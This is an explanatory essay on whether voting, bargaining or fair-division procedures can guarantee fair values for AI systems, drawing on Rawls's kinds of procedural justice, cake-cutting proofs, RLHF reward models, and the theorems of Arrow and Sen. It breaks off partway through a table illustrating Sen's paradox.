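# Can a Voting, Bargaining or Fair-Division Procedure Guarantee Fair Values for AI?

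## Rawls's three kinds of fair procedure and the problem of choosing values for AI

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots must decide how those systems behave when people want different things from them. For example, a chatbot can present both sides of a contested policy or recommend one, and it can carry out or refuse a request that some people find offensive. A *value specification* is the objective, scoring function or set of written principles that determines these choices. The *stakeholders* are the people or groups whose views should count in setting it.

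Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have devised formal procedures for turning conflicting views into one collective decision, and several of these are now candidates for setting the values of AI systems. They include voting rules, models of bargaining, schemes of proportional representation, and the moral parliament, an assembly (usually imagined) in which moral theories hold seats. Some come with mathematical proofs about their results. Whether such a proof guarantees fairness depends on the kind of procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedures. A perfect procedure always produces an outcome that is fair by a standard fixed beforehand. An imperfect procedure aims at such a standard but can miss it. A pure procedure has no such standard, so its outcome is fair because people followed the procedure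 properly.

### A disagreement about one answer

For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed them invented requests to a chatbot. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal. Participants ranked four possible responses to each request, then rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

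No single response to the Senegal request can satisfy all the criteria for it. One criterion limits the response to economics, with no moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Another requires the response to point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women. A third requires it to include the Islamic context that explains why people in rural Senegal accept the practice. All three had positive average ratings, although any criterion added by a participant was rated only by that participant.

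Hitzig and colleagues also produced a short list for each request. They used a language model and human reviewers to pick up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. The criteria on the Senegal short list are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. The list omits the Islamic context and the ban on moral commentary, so only some participants got what they wanted. The researchers do not present the result as the one correct answer, and acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among the people they surveyed.

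Such disagreement is far from universal. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, compared participants' rankings with the company's own written rules and found agreement about 80% of the time. This figure is rough because a language model applied the rules, and its earlier training had involved data on human preferences. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The report acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on these topics.

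### How developers give a model its values

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The developer recruits annotators, who see a request and two responses to it and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a *reward model*, a function that gives any response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

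The usual formula for the reward model links scores to the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A reward model fitted to only these two responses scores A about 0.85 higher than B. The gap is the same whether all the annotators share one view of which response is better and pick the wrong one 30% of the time by mistake, or 70% firmly hold one view and 30% firmly hold the opposite view. The standard method, as Halpern and colleagues explain, treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth. Where the disagreement is real, fitting a reward model combines people's preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. Some annotators may also have no settled preference and answer only because the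 task requires it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should examine this problem before they ask how to combine the answers.

Developers also write their values down. A *constitution* here is a document of principles that a developer uses to train a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses such principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses, so that the developer relies less on human feedback. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, the set of written rules in the 80% comparison. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain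 of command that includes this document, even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case.

Written principles do not remove the need to combine views, because someone still has to choose the principles, and someone or something has to resolve conflicts between them. For example, a constitution can include both honesty and kindness, but the two will conflict when a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem.

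### What a procedure needs to know about people

Any procedure for combining views starts from a record of those views. In the standard framework, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each person ranks the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. A *preference profile* is the list of these rankings, one for each person. A preference aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking.

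Rankings don't show how much people care. A *utility* is a number that represents how good an option is for a person, and a profile can list utilities instead of rankings. The difference matters when stakes are unequal. For example, three stakeholders might compare two responses to the Senegal request, one confined to economics and one that also covers harm to women. Two prefer the confined response by 1 unit of utility each, and the third prefers the fuller response by 5 units. The majority favours the confined response, but the fuller response has the higher total utility, by 3 units.

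That total depends on an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgment of whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Utilities alone don't supply this comparison, because the units of each person's scale are a matter of convention, like those of a temperature scale. If we divide the lone stakeholder's numbers by ten, they describe that person's preferences as well as before, but the 5 units become 0.5 and the confined response now has the higher total. Rawls pointed out that adding up utilities requires both a numerical measure for each person and some way of matching one person's scale to another's. He warned that such judgments may rest on ethical assumptions, bias or self-interest. He also thought that the dispute about measurement distracts from the more basic question of whether the total is the right thing to maximise at all.

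Hitzig and colleagues make a comparison of this kind in the OpenAI survey. When they average ratings on the scale from −10 to 10, they treat one participant's 8 as equal to another's. A participant who gives every criterion an extreme rating has more influence on the average than one who stays near the middle. Treating participants' ratings as comparable may be a sensible convention, but the ratings alone cannot justify it.

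### The cake, the trial and the bets

Rawls introduced his three kinds of procedure in section 14 of the book (the 1999 revised edition keeps the passage), where he was discussing how a society distributes income and opportunity. His first example was several people dividing a cake, and he assumed that the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, after everyone else has picked. Because the cutter wants the largest possible share, they make the pieces equal.

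The example has two features that make the procedure perfect. People can define an independent criterion of a fair division, before the procedure and separately from it, and they can devise a procedure that is sure to meet that criterion. Rawls briefly mentioned some assumptions, such as that the cutter can cut equal pieces and wants as much cake as possible, and then set them aside as details. He added that perfect procedural justice is "rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest".

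*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses a slightly different criterion. In its example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses, and the outcome is fair if each person receives at least half the cake by their own estimation. This criterion and the requirement of equal slices can give different results when one person likes icing and the other does not.

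A criminal trial is the standard example of an imperfect procedure. The court has a clear criterion for the right verdict, which is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the offence. Lawmakers design rules of evidence to serve this aim, and different rules may work better in different circumstances, but no feasible set of rules always leads to the right verdict. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person. Rawls noted that such an injustice need not be anyone's fault, because it can come from an unlucky combination of circumstances.

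Rawls's example of a pure procedure is gambling. Suppose several people make a series of fair bets, meaning that nobody can expect to gain on average, everyone bets voluntarily and nobody cheats. Whatever distribution of money results is fair, or at least not unfair. Because there is no criterion for the right distribution apart from the bets, Rawls argued that people must actually carry out the procedure. Fair bets could lead to any division of the original stakes, so if it were enough that fair bets *could have* led to a division, every division would be fair. By the same reasoning, if a model's values are supposed to be fair because they result from a fair vote among stakeholders, the developer must hold that vote and can't just train the model on a guess about its result.

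"Perfect" is a technical label, and a pure procedure is not a failed attempt at a perfect one. Rawls wanted to treat the distribution of income as purely procedural within just institutions. A utilitarian, who judges every distribution by the total satisfaction it produces, has an independent criterion and would regard the same institutions as an imperfect means of meeting it. So the classification depends on both the procedure's rules and the criterion someone brings to it.

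### Turning the distinction into a test

Applying the passage to a value specification raises two questions. Is there a criterion for a fair outcome that is fixed before anyone runs the procedure? And is the procedure certain to produce an outcome that meets that criterion, given stated assumptions about the participants?

Let P be a preference profile, F(P) the outcome that procedure F produces from it, and C(P) the set of outcomes that are fair according to the criterion. The procedure is perfect relative to C if F(P) is in C(P) for every profile that the assumptions allow.

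If the fair outcome is defined as whatever the procedure produces, so that C(P) contains only F(P), every procedure passes this test. A rule that always follows the wishes of the developer's chief executive would be perfect, and so would a rule that picks the response whose first letter comes earliest in the alphabet. The criterion therefore has to be independent of the procedure. Political philosophers make the same demand when they assess democracy by the correctness of its decisions. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* explains that, on such accounts, a correct decision exists independently of the process that people actually use. AI developers can fail to meet this demand by measuring success with the same approval scores that they trained the model to raise. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system that maximises the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure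 and not necessarily with justice.

A guarantee of fairness needs a criterion that is not only independent of the procedure but also captures a substantial part of what people mean by fairness. The criterion "every outcome is fair" refers to no procedure, but every procedure meets it. A more reasonable criterion is that there should be no other available outcome that every stakeholder prefers. The alphabetical rule can violate this criterion. But a rule that always selects one particular stakeholder's favourite outcome is sure to satisfy it, since that stakeholder never prefers anything else, so dictatorship counts as a perfect procedure by this criterion.

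People can agree on a criterion without knowing which outcome will satisfy it, so the search for one isn't hopeless just because nobody knows the right answer to the Senegal request. Before a trial, the judge knows what would make a verdict correct but not which verdict that is. The people around the cake can agree that each should receive at least an equal share by his or her own valuation without knowing where the cuts will be. If they already knew the outcome, they would hardly need a procedure. A criterion may also allow several outcomes, so declining to name a single correct response, as Hitzig and colleagues do, leaves open whether some responses would be unfair to some of the participants.

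A better objection is that people who disagree about values may also disagree about the criterion. One person may think a value specification is fair if most people accept it, while another thinks it is fair only if it protects certain rights, whatever the majority prefers. *Justice After Identity* takes the second view of discriminatory policies, holding that popularity would not make them just. Voting on the criterion doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the vote needs a rule, and people can dispute whether that rule is fair. Rawls avoids this problem in the cake example by assuming that an equal division is fair, but the corresponding assumption for AI systems needs an argument.

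A proof that a procedure is fair covers only the inputs the procedure receives. If fairness depends on what stakeholders really want, and some of them misreport their preferences or have none, a rule can process every report correctly and still produce an unfair result. Whether a procedure can guarantee a fair value specification therefore depends on the kind of details that Rawls could ignore in his cake example, where his argument didn't rely on them.

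The criterion for judging RLHF depends on the annotators' role, even though their task may be the same in each. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles in which annotators extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority. If they extend the designers' judgment, the standard outside the procedure is what the designers would have said, which is not a standard of fairness among stakeholders. If they provide evidence of which response is in fact better, RLHF resembles a criminal trial, and even careful, well-chosen annotators can get it wrong. If they have the authority to decide, RLHF is closer to a pure procedure, and its fairness depends on who takes part and on what terms.

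## Why cutting a cake works, and how a shared value specification differs

When two people share a cake, *divide-and-choose* meets both of Rawls's conditions for a perfect procedure. One person cuts the cake into two pieces, the other picks one, and the cutter keeps the remaining piece. The proof is short, but it relies on several features of cakes that an AI system's values may not share. Writing it out makes those features easier to see.

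### Divide-and-choose

Mathematicians treat the cake as a line from 0 to 1. Each person i has a valuation V_i, which gives every piece a value, with the whole cake worth 1. Valuations are *additive*, so two separate pieces together are worth the sum of their values. The cake is also divisible at any point, so a person can always cut off a piece of exactly the value they want.

Let A be the cutter and B the chooser. A cuts the cake into pieces X and Y so that V_A(X) = V_A(Y) = 1/2. B takes the piece B prefers, which is worth at least 1/2 to B because V_B(X) + V_B(Y) = 1. A keeps the other piece, which is worth exactly 1/2 to A whatever B chose. Each person therefore gets a *proportional share*, which for n people means at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation.

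The proof doesn't depend on comparing A's enjoyment with B's. A doesn't have to know B's tastes or trust B.

Suppose the left half of the cake has icing and the right half is plain. A values the iced half at 0.8 and the plain half at 0.2, while B cares only about size. A cuts the cake into two pieces that A values equally, so the cut falls inside the icing, 0.3125 of the way from the left edge. B takes the larger piece, about 69% of the cake, and A keeps the other 31%, which A values at 0.5.

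This outcome gives each person at least half the cake by their own estimation, which is the criterion in *Procedural justice*. It does not meet Rawls's criterion of an equal division if "equal" refers to the size of the pieces. Cutting the cake in the middle makes the pieces the same size but can fail the first criterion, because A might get the plain half, which is worth only 0.2 of the whole cake to A.

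### More than two people

Rawls's version, in which the cutter picks last, works for any number of people if they all measure the cake the same way, for example by weight. They then agree on which piece is smallest, and the others leave it for the cutter.

The method can fail when tastes differ. Suppose A cuts the cake into three pieces that A values equally, and the three people value them as follows.

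| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B picks first and takes piece 1. C picks next and can get only 0.1, less than a third of a proportional share, even though everyone followed the rules and A cut as evenly as possible. A takes the last piece, worth 1/3 to A. Cutting evenly guarantees the cutter 1/3. The first person to pick is also guaranteed at least 1/3, since the best of three pieces with a total value of 1 must be worth at least that much, but anyone who picks between the first person and the cutter has no such guarantee.

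Hugo Steinhaus, a Polish mathematician, introduced the proportional criterion in the 1940s, according to *Fair and Square*, a paper on dividing land. He had a method for three people but could not extend it to four, as the textbook chapter *Cake-Division Procedures*, from Macmillan, recounts, so he gave the problem to colleagues. Two of them, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, solved it with the *last-diminisher* procedure, which Steinhaus published in 1948. It has four steps:

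1. One person marks off a piece that they value at exactly 1/n.
2. The others inspect the piece in turn. Anyone who values it at more than 1/n trims it until it is worth exactly 1/n to them, and the trimmings go back to the rest of the cake.
3. The last person to trim the piece takes it and leaves. If nobody trimmed it, the person who marked it takes it.
4. The remaining people repeat the process with the rest of the cake, and the final two use divide-and-choose.

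The person who leaves has a piece worth exactly 1/n to them. Everyone who stays values that piece at no more than 1/n, because they either declined to trim it or trimmed it to 1/n before someone else made it smaller. So each of them values the rest of the cake at at least (n − 1)/n. If these n − 1 people divide the rest proportionally, each gets at least 1/n of the original cake. The same argument applies at every round until two people are left.

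In the example, suppose A marks off piece 1 and value is spread evenly within each piece. B trims off a sixth of it. C still values what remains at about 0.67, so C trims it to five-twelfths of piece 1's original size and takes it, which gives C a share C values at 1/3. A values the rest of the cake at 0.86 and B values it at 0.83, so divide-and-choose gives them at least 0.43 and 0.42 respectively. Anyone who follows the procedure gets a proportional share, even if all the others conspire against them.

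### Envy and the cost of avoiding it

Someone with a proportional share can still prefer another person's piece. Suppose A cuts the remaining cake into two pieces that A values equally, one containing part of piece 2 and the rest of piece 1. B prefers that piece and takes it. C values B's piece at 0.54 and their own at 0.33.

A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's piece, that is, if V_i(X_i) ≥ V_i(X_j) for every pair of people i and j, where X_i is the piece that i gets. An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional, because the n pieces are worth 1 in total to each person, and a person who values their own piece at least as much as every other must value it at 1/n or more. A proportional division is always envy-free for two people, but not always for three, as C's case shows.

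Finding an envy-free division is much harder than finding a proportional one. Researchers measure the difficulty by counting queries. In each query, one person reports the value of a given stretch of cake or marks the point at which a stretch reaches a given value. In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a method that always finishes, but the number of queries it may need has no upper limit, even with four people. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016) gave the first method with a limit that depends only on the number of people.

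That limit is a tower of six n's, n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))). For three people, the top three levels come to 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, with three more levels below them. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) reduced the limit to 2^n times a power of n. *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) then gave a randomised method whose average number of queries grows roughly as n^30. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) has since reported a limit proportional to n^6 log n for a method that doesn't use chance. Every method needs at least about n² queries in the worst case. The 2026 results are preprints, although Aziz also reports a computer-checked proof of the main theorem, which has a slightly higher limit.

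These methods share a central idea. People first divide part of the cake without envy and set the rest, R, aside. Person i *dominates* person j if i would not envy j even if j received all of R:

V_i(X_i) − V_i(X_j) ≥ V_i(R).

Once everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can leave with what they have. The group then divides R by the same method, and no way of dividing it among themselves can make the outsiders envious. Most of the procedure is devoted to creating enough domination for this to happen.

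So a perfect procedure exists for envy-freeness too, but participants may have to take the proof on trust. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, 2026) reports that two researchers found an error in an early version of Aziz and Mackenzie's method. They have since revised the method, and Psomas knows of no error in the revision. But Psomas also admits to not understanding the solution and writes that few specialists do. The paper offers a method that is slower than Ye and Bai's but has a proof short enough to teach.

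### Dishonest answers and unequal roles

All these guarantees are for people who answer honestly. As Aziz and Mackenzie point out, an honest person in an envy-free procedure will not envy anyone, even if others lie. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. Divide-and-choose is not strategyproof, because if A knows that B cares only about size, A can cut the iced cake at 0.499. B then takes the larger piece, and A gets nearly all the icing, worth about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The trick is risky, because a chooser who loved icing would take the smaller piece and leave A with about 0.2.

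For many years, researchers did not know whether a better procedure could remove this incentive. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that no deterministic procedure (one that doesn't use chance) is both strategyproof and proportional for all valuations. They constructed six small examples and showed that no deterministic procedure can meet both conditions in all six. The result holds even if there are only two people, both value every part of the cake, and the procedure can throw some cake away.

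Bu and colleagues assumed that people report their full valuations at once. When people instead answer queries one by one, they have more opportunities to manipulate the result, and the impossibility is more severe. Brânzei and Miltersen's *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting* (2015) showed that, under mild technical conditions, a deterministic strategyproof method for two people must always give the whole cake to the same person. With more people, at least one person always gets nothing.

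One exception is a strategyproof and envy-free method that works if each person likes certain parts of the cake equally and places no value on the rest. According to *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026), randomised methods can also be envy-free every time while ensuring that nobody raises their average result by lying. But Bu and colleagues warn that people differ in their attitudes to risk, and may distrust the source of the randomness or feel unfairly treated if they are unlucky.

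Divide-and-choose isn't strategyproof, but one person's lie can't deprive an honest person of a proportional share. When A cuts at 0.499, B still gets 50.1% of the cake. A's gain comes from the extra value that an honest cut would have left to B. The procedure is therefore fair if fairness means only that every honest person gets a proportional share, but not if it also means that nobody should profit from a lie.

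The roles are unequal too. In the honest version, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.69. A has no reason to envy B's piece but might well prefer to be the chooser. Tossing a coin for the roles gives both people the same chance of choosing, but one of them still ends up as the cutter. Alternatively, each person can mark their own halfway point, and they can cut midway between the two marks and each take the side with their own mark. In the example, A's mark is at 0.3125 and B's is at 0.5, so the cut falls at about 0.41. A then gets 0.65 and B gets 0.59 by their own valuations.

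This treats the two people alike but still rewards lying, since A can gain by moving the left-hand mark almost up to B's. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) describes the same manipulation in another procedure. The unequal roles in divide-and-choose don't matter if fairness concerns only the final pieces, but divide-and-choose is unfair if the roles must be equal too.

### Features of the cake that a value specification may lack

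The guarantees depend on six features of the cake problem:

- The cake is fixed before anyone cuts it.
- Everyone knows who the claimants are.
- The claims are equal.
- The cake is divisible.
- People consume their pieces privately and care only about their own.
- Each person's self-interest is enough to produce a fair division.

A value specification has no fixed contents at the start, so someone has to write the candidate responses or principles, and this limits what everyone else can choose. Participants in OpenAI's survey, for example, could rank only the four responses they were given. A procedure might treat those four responses fairly and still disappoint a stakeholder whose preferred response was missing. Dividing a cake would raise the same problem if someone removed the icing first.

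The people sharing a cake know how many they are, and that number determines the size of a proportional share. An AI system also affects people who never use it, such as the people its users ask about, and stakeholders may disagree about which of them count. The last-diminisher procedure protects people by letting them trim a piece they think is too large, which someone who isn't present can't do.

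Equal claims are the easiest of these conditions to relax. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* gives a procedure for people who are entitled to different fractions of the cake, but they must agree on the fractions first. A woman in a polygynous marriage in rural Senegal arguably has a stronger claim over how a chatbot describes polygyny than a survey participant in another country. How much stronger is a question about values, which a cake-cutting procedure can't answer.

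Divisibility makes a proportional division possible. We can apply the same criterion to a value specification by assigning each stakeholder a utility of 1 for their best available option and 0 for their worst. Suppose two stakeholders must choose between a chatbot that recommends a policy and one that presents both sides. If they prefer different options, each option gives one stakeholder a utility of 1 and the other 0, so neither option gives both at least 1/2. In the notation of the earlier test, the set of fair outcomes C(P) is empty, so no procedure can be perfect relative to this criterion.

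A compromise might help, such as a chatbot that presents both sides and makes a recommendation only on request. This option meets the criterion if each stakeholder values it at 0.6, but not if they value it at 0.4. Mathematics guarantees that a cake can be divided fairly, but whether a fair specification exists depends on what the stakeholders want. A developer could restore some divisibility with a lottery, a mixture of responses or several models, but one who writes a single specification for everyone has to choose one option.

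Cake is also private. Once B has eaten a slice, A can't have it, and A has no other interest in what B eats. Some AI behaviour is similar, such as the length of a chatbot's replies to a particular user. But with a shared specification, every stakeholder receives the whole of it. This makes envy-freeness useless as a test, because nobody can prefer another person's "piece" when all the pieces are the same. Even a specification that one person imposed on all the others is envy-free.

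The number 1/n also loses its rationale. A thousandth of a cake is a reasonable share for one of 1,000 people because they have to split a limited amount. When one person benefits from a specification, that doesn't leave less of it for the others. If one available specification gives all 1,000 stakeholders a utility of 0.9, it would be strange to call another one fair because it gives each of them 0.001. Yet a stakeholder whose worst option wins gets 0, which is less than even this tiny share.

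Giving people separate AI systems would not solve the problem if they care how those systems treat others. Suppose A and B each have an assistant that is either permissive or strict about offensive requests. B's utility is 1 if B's assistant is permissive and 0 if it is strict. A thinks no AI system should produce offensive material, and gets 0.2 if A's own assistant is strict and another 0.8 if B's is. If each person controls their own assistant, B gets 1 and A gets only 0.2. If the developer makes B's assistant strict, A gets at least 0.8 but B gets 0. No combination of settings gives both of them 1/2. With a cake, A could let B have a slice in return for a large enough slice elsewhere, but here A objects to the very thing B wants.

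Economists call such effects on other people *externalities*, and cake-cutting research covers some of them. Bu and colleagues cite a finding that the strategyproof method for people who like certain parts of the cake equally still works in a setting with externalities. That result does not help A and B, because no fair outcome exists for them.

A developer could ignore what people want from other people's assistants, but this would also exclude concern for third parties. For example, the criterion that a response about polygyny should mention its drawbacks for women may come from someone who has nothing personally to gain from it. Stakeholders also disagree about whether such concerns should count.

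In divide-and-choose, the cutter gets the piece that the chooser leaves, so self-interest leads the cutter to divide the cake fairly. If a developer imitated this by writing two specifications and letting the public pick one, it could write two that suit the company equally well and that the public dislikes equally. A cutter can't do this to a chooser, B, because B's values for the two pieces, X and Y, satisfy V_B(X) + V_B(Y) = 1, so making one piece worse for B makes the other better. The public's utilities for two specifications need not have a fixed sum, and both can be 0. The public could refuse both, but the value of that right depends on what happens after a refusal.

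## Voting rules: several standards of fairness that cannot all be met

Groups that have to choose a single option usually vote. Voting doesn't require a divisible good or private shares, so it suits a shared value specification better than cake-cutting does. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of voting rules and other ways of combining individual preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that AI developers should draw on this theory when people give conflicting feedback.

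They object that in standard RLHF nobody deliberately chooses the rule that combines people's views. In the basic version they describe, one annotator ranks the responses to each request. They propose that several people rank the same responses, and that the developer combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule and train the reward model on the collective ranking. In another version of the proposal, the developer trains a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, simulates a representative sample of stakeholders and combines the predicted ratings. Rawls's point about bets counts against treating this second version as a pure procedure, because the people it represents have not voted.

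Conitzer and colleagues expect explicit voting to produce fairer systems, more accurate answers on factual questions and wider acceptance. They leave open which voting rule to use, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

### Five annotators and two winners

Suppose a developer has three possible responses to the request about polygyny in Senegal. Response A covers only the economic advantages, B covers the advantages and the drawbacks for women, and C is mostly about the drawbacks. Five annotators rank them:

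| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | A | B | C |
| Two annotators | B | C | A |

The pattern of votes comes from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, who used colours instead of responses.

The *Borda rule* uses everyone's full ranking. With three options, an option gets 2 points each time someone ranks it first, 1 point for second place and 0 for third. The rule then ranks the options by total points. A gets 6 points (3 × 2), B gets 7 (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and C gets 2, so B wins.

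A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. The *Copeland rule* ranks options by how many of these contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Only the winner of each contest matters, so B's 5–0 victory over C counts the same as A's 3–2 victory over B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the Borda result counterintuitive because a majority of the annotators put A first. But two of the five annotators put A last, and none put B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, and note the standard criticism that it can reward bland options over distinctive ones. The dispute matters for current AI systems because standard reward-model training, under idealised conditions, ranks responses in the Borda order.

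### Cycles and lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a *Condorcet cycle*. The Borda rule gives each response 3 points and the Copeland rule gives each one victory, so both rules end in a three-way tie.

No single set of scores can represent these majorities. Under the usual reward-model formula, a response that two-thirds of annotators prefer should score about 0.69 higher than its rival. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, but these three differences must add up to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes this point with a similar example.

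Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose using chance instead. A *lottery* assigns each option a probability. Let M(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is a *maximal lottery* if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum covers every pair of options x and y. In other words, if we draw one option from p and one from q, the option from p gets at least as many votes on average. The inputs are the head-to-head margins, and the output is a set of probabilities.

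For the five annotators, the maximal lottery chooses A with certainty, as it always does with a Condorcet winner. In the cycle, it gives each response a probability of 1/3. A lottery with probabilities of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C would lose to C by an average of a quarter of a vote, because it would pick A, which loses to C, half the time.

Rules can disagree more sharply when the majorities in a cycle differ in size. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Conitzer and colleagues apply three rules to these votes: the Borda rule; *instant runoff*, which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices; and *ranked pairs*, which here ignores the narrowest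 majority in the cycle. The table shows the outcomes of these rules, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery for all three sets of votes.

| Rule | Five annotators | Three annotators | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | tie | C |
| Copeland | A | tie | tie |
| Instant runoff | A | tie | A |
| Ranked pairs | A | tie | B |
| Maximal lottery | A | 1/3 each | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

With 23 voters, each of the three options wins under at least one rule.

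How often developers would encounter cycles depends on how people's rankings vary. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, found by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle when there are three responses. They also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three annotators each pick a ranking of n responses at random, with all rankings equally likely, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

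1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A similar bound holds when some responses are more popular than others, provided that the differences in popularity stay within fixed limits.

This result is about growing lists of responses, though Dong and colleagues describe it as being about growing pools of annotators. Adding annotators can make a cycle less likely. In the version with unequal popularity, each response i has a weight λ_i, and an annotator prefers i to j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is more than half whenever i has the larger weight. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights all differ, then with enough annotators the majorities will almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which can't form a cycle.

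A cycle also doesn't prevent the choice of a winner if another response beats every response in it. Liu and colleagues found that such winners also become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators and equally likely rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But in these models every response is reasonably competitive, whereas real annotators might all reject a response that is rude or false. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that cycles occur in real data, but their theorems don't show how common cycles are among real annotators.

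### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the trouble extends beyond these particular rules. His theorem concerns any rule that turns a preference profile into a collective ranking. The ranking must compare every pair of options and be *transitive*, which means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. With a finite number of people and at least three options, no rule of this kind meets all four of these conditions:

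- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a collective ranking for every possible profile.
- *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else wants.

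A short argument shows why the conditions conflict in the special case of three annotators and a rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike. In the cycle, if the rule put A above B, then by symmetry it would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is not a transitive ranking. Putting B above A fails for the same reason, so A and B must tie. Two annotators prefer A to B in this profile and one prefers B to A, so by independence and equal treatment, the rule must declare a tie whenever annotators split two to one over any pair.

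Now suppose two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them B, C, A. They split two to one on A versus B and on A versus C, so A ties with both. By transitivity, B and C tie. But all three annotators prefer B to C, so the Pareto principle requires B to be above C. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this argument because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that there be no dictator.

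Each familiar rule fails at least one standard. Deciding every pair by majority vote satisfies independence but can produce a cycle. The Borda rule always produces a ranking but violates independence. If the two annotators in the minority change their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, the totals become 8 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. A overtakes B even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B. The Copeland rule also violates independence. In the three-annotator cycle, if the person who ranks the responses C, A, B moves C to the bottom, A goes from a tie with B to first place.

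### Sen's paradox and the case against universal alignment

The economist Amartya Sen showed that protecting personal choices can conflict with the Pareto principle, even without assuming independence or transitivity. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each be decisive over some pair of options, meaning that the group never chooses whichever of the two that person likes less. Sen proved that no rule that chooses at least one option from every profile can satisfy unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and minimal liberalism together.

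Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a book that Prude finds obscene. To adapt it to AI assistants, suppose the developer can give a permissive assistant to Prude only, to Lewd only, or to neither. Prude's first choice is for neither to have it, but he would rather have it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have it, his second is to have it himself, and his last is for neither to have it.

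| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither | Prude only | Lewd only |
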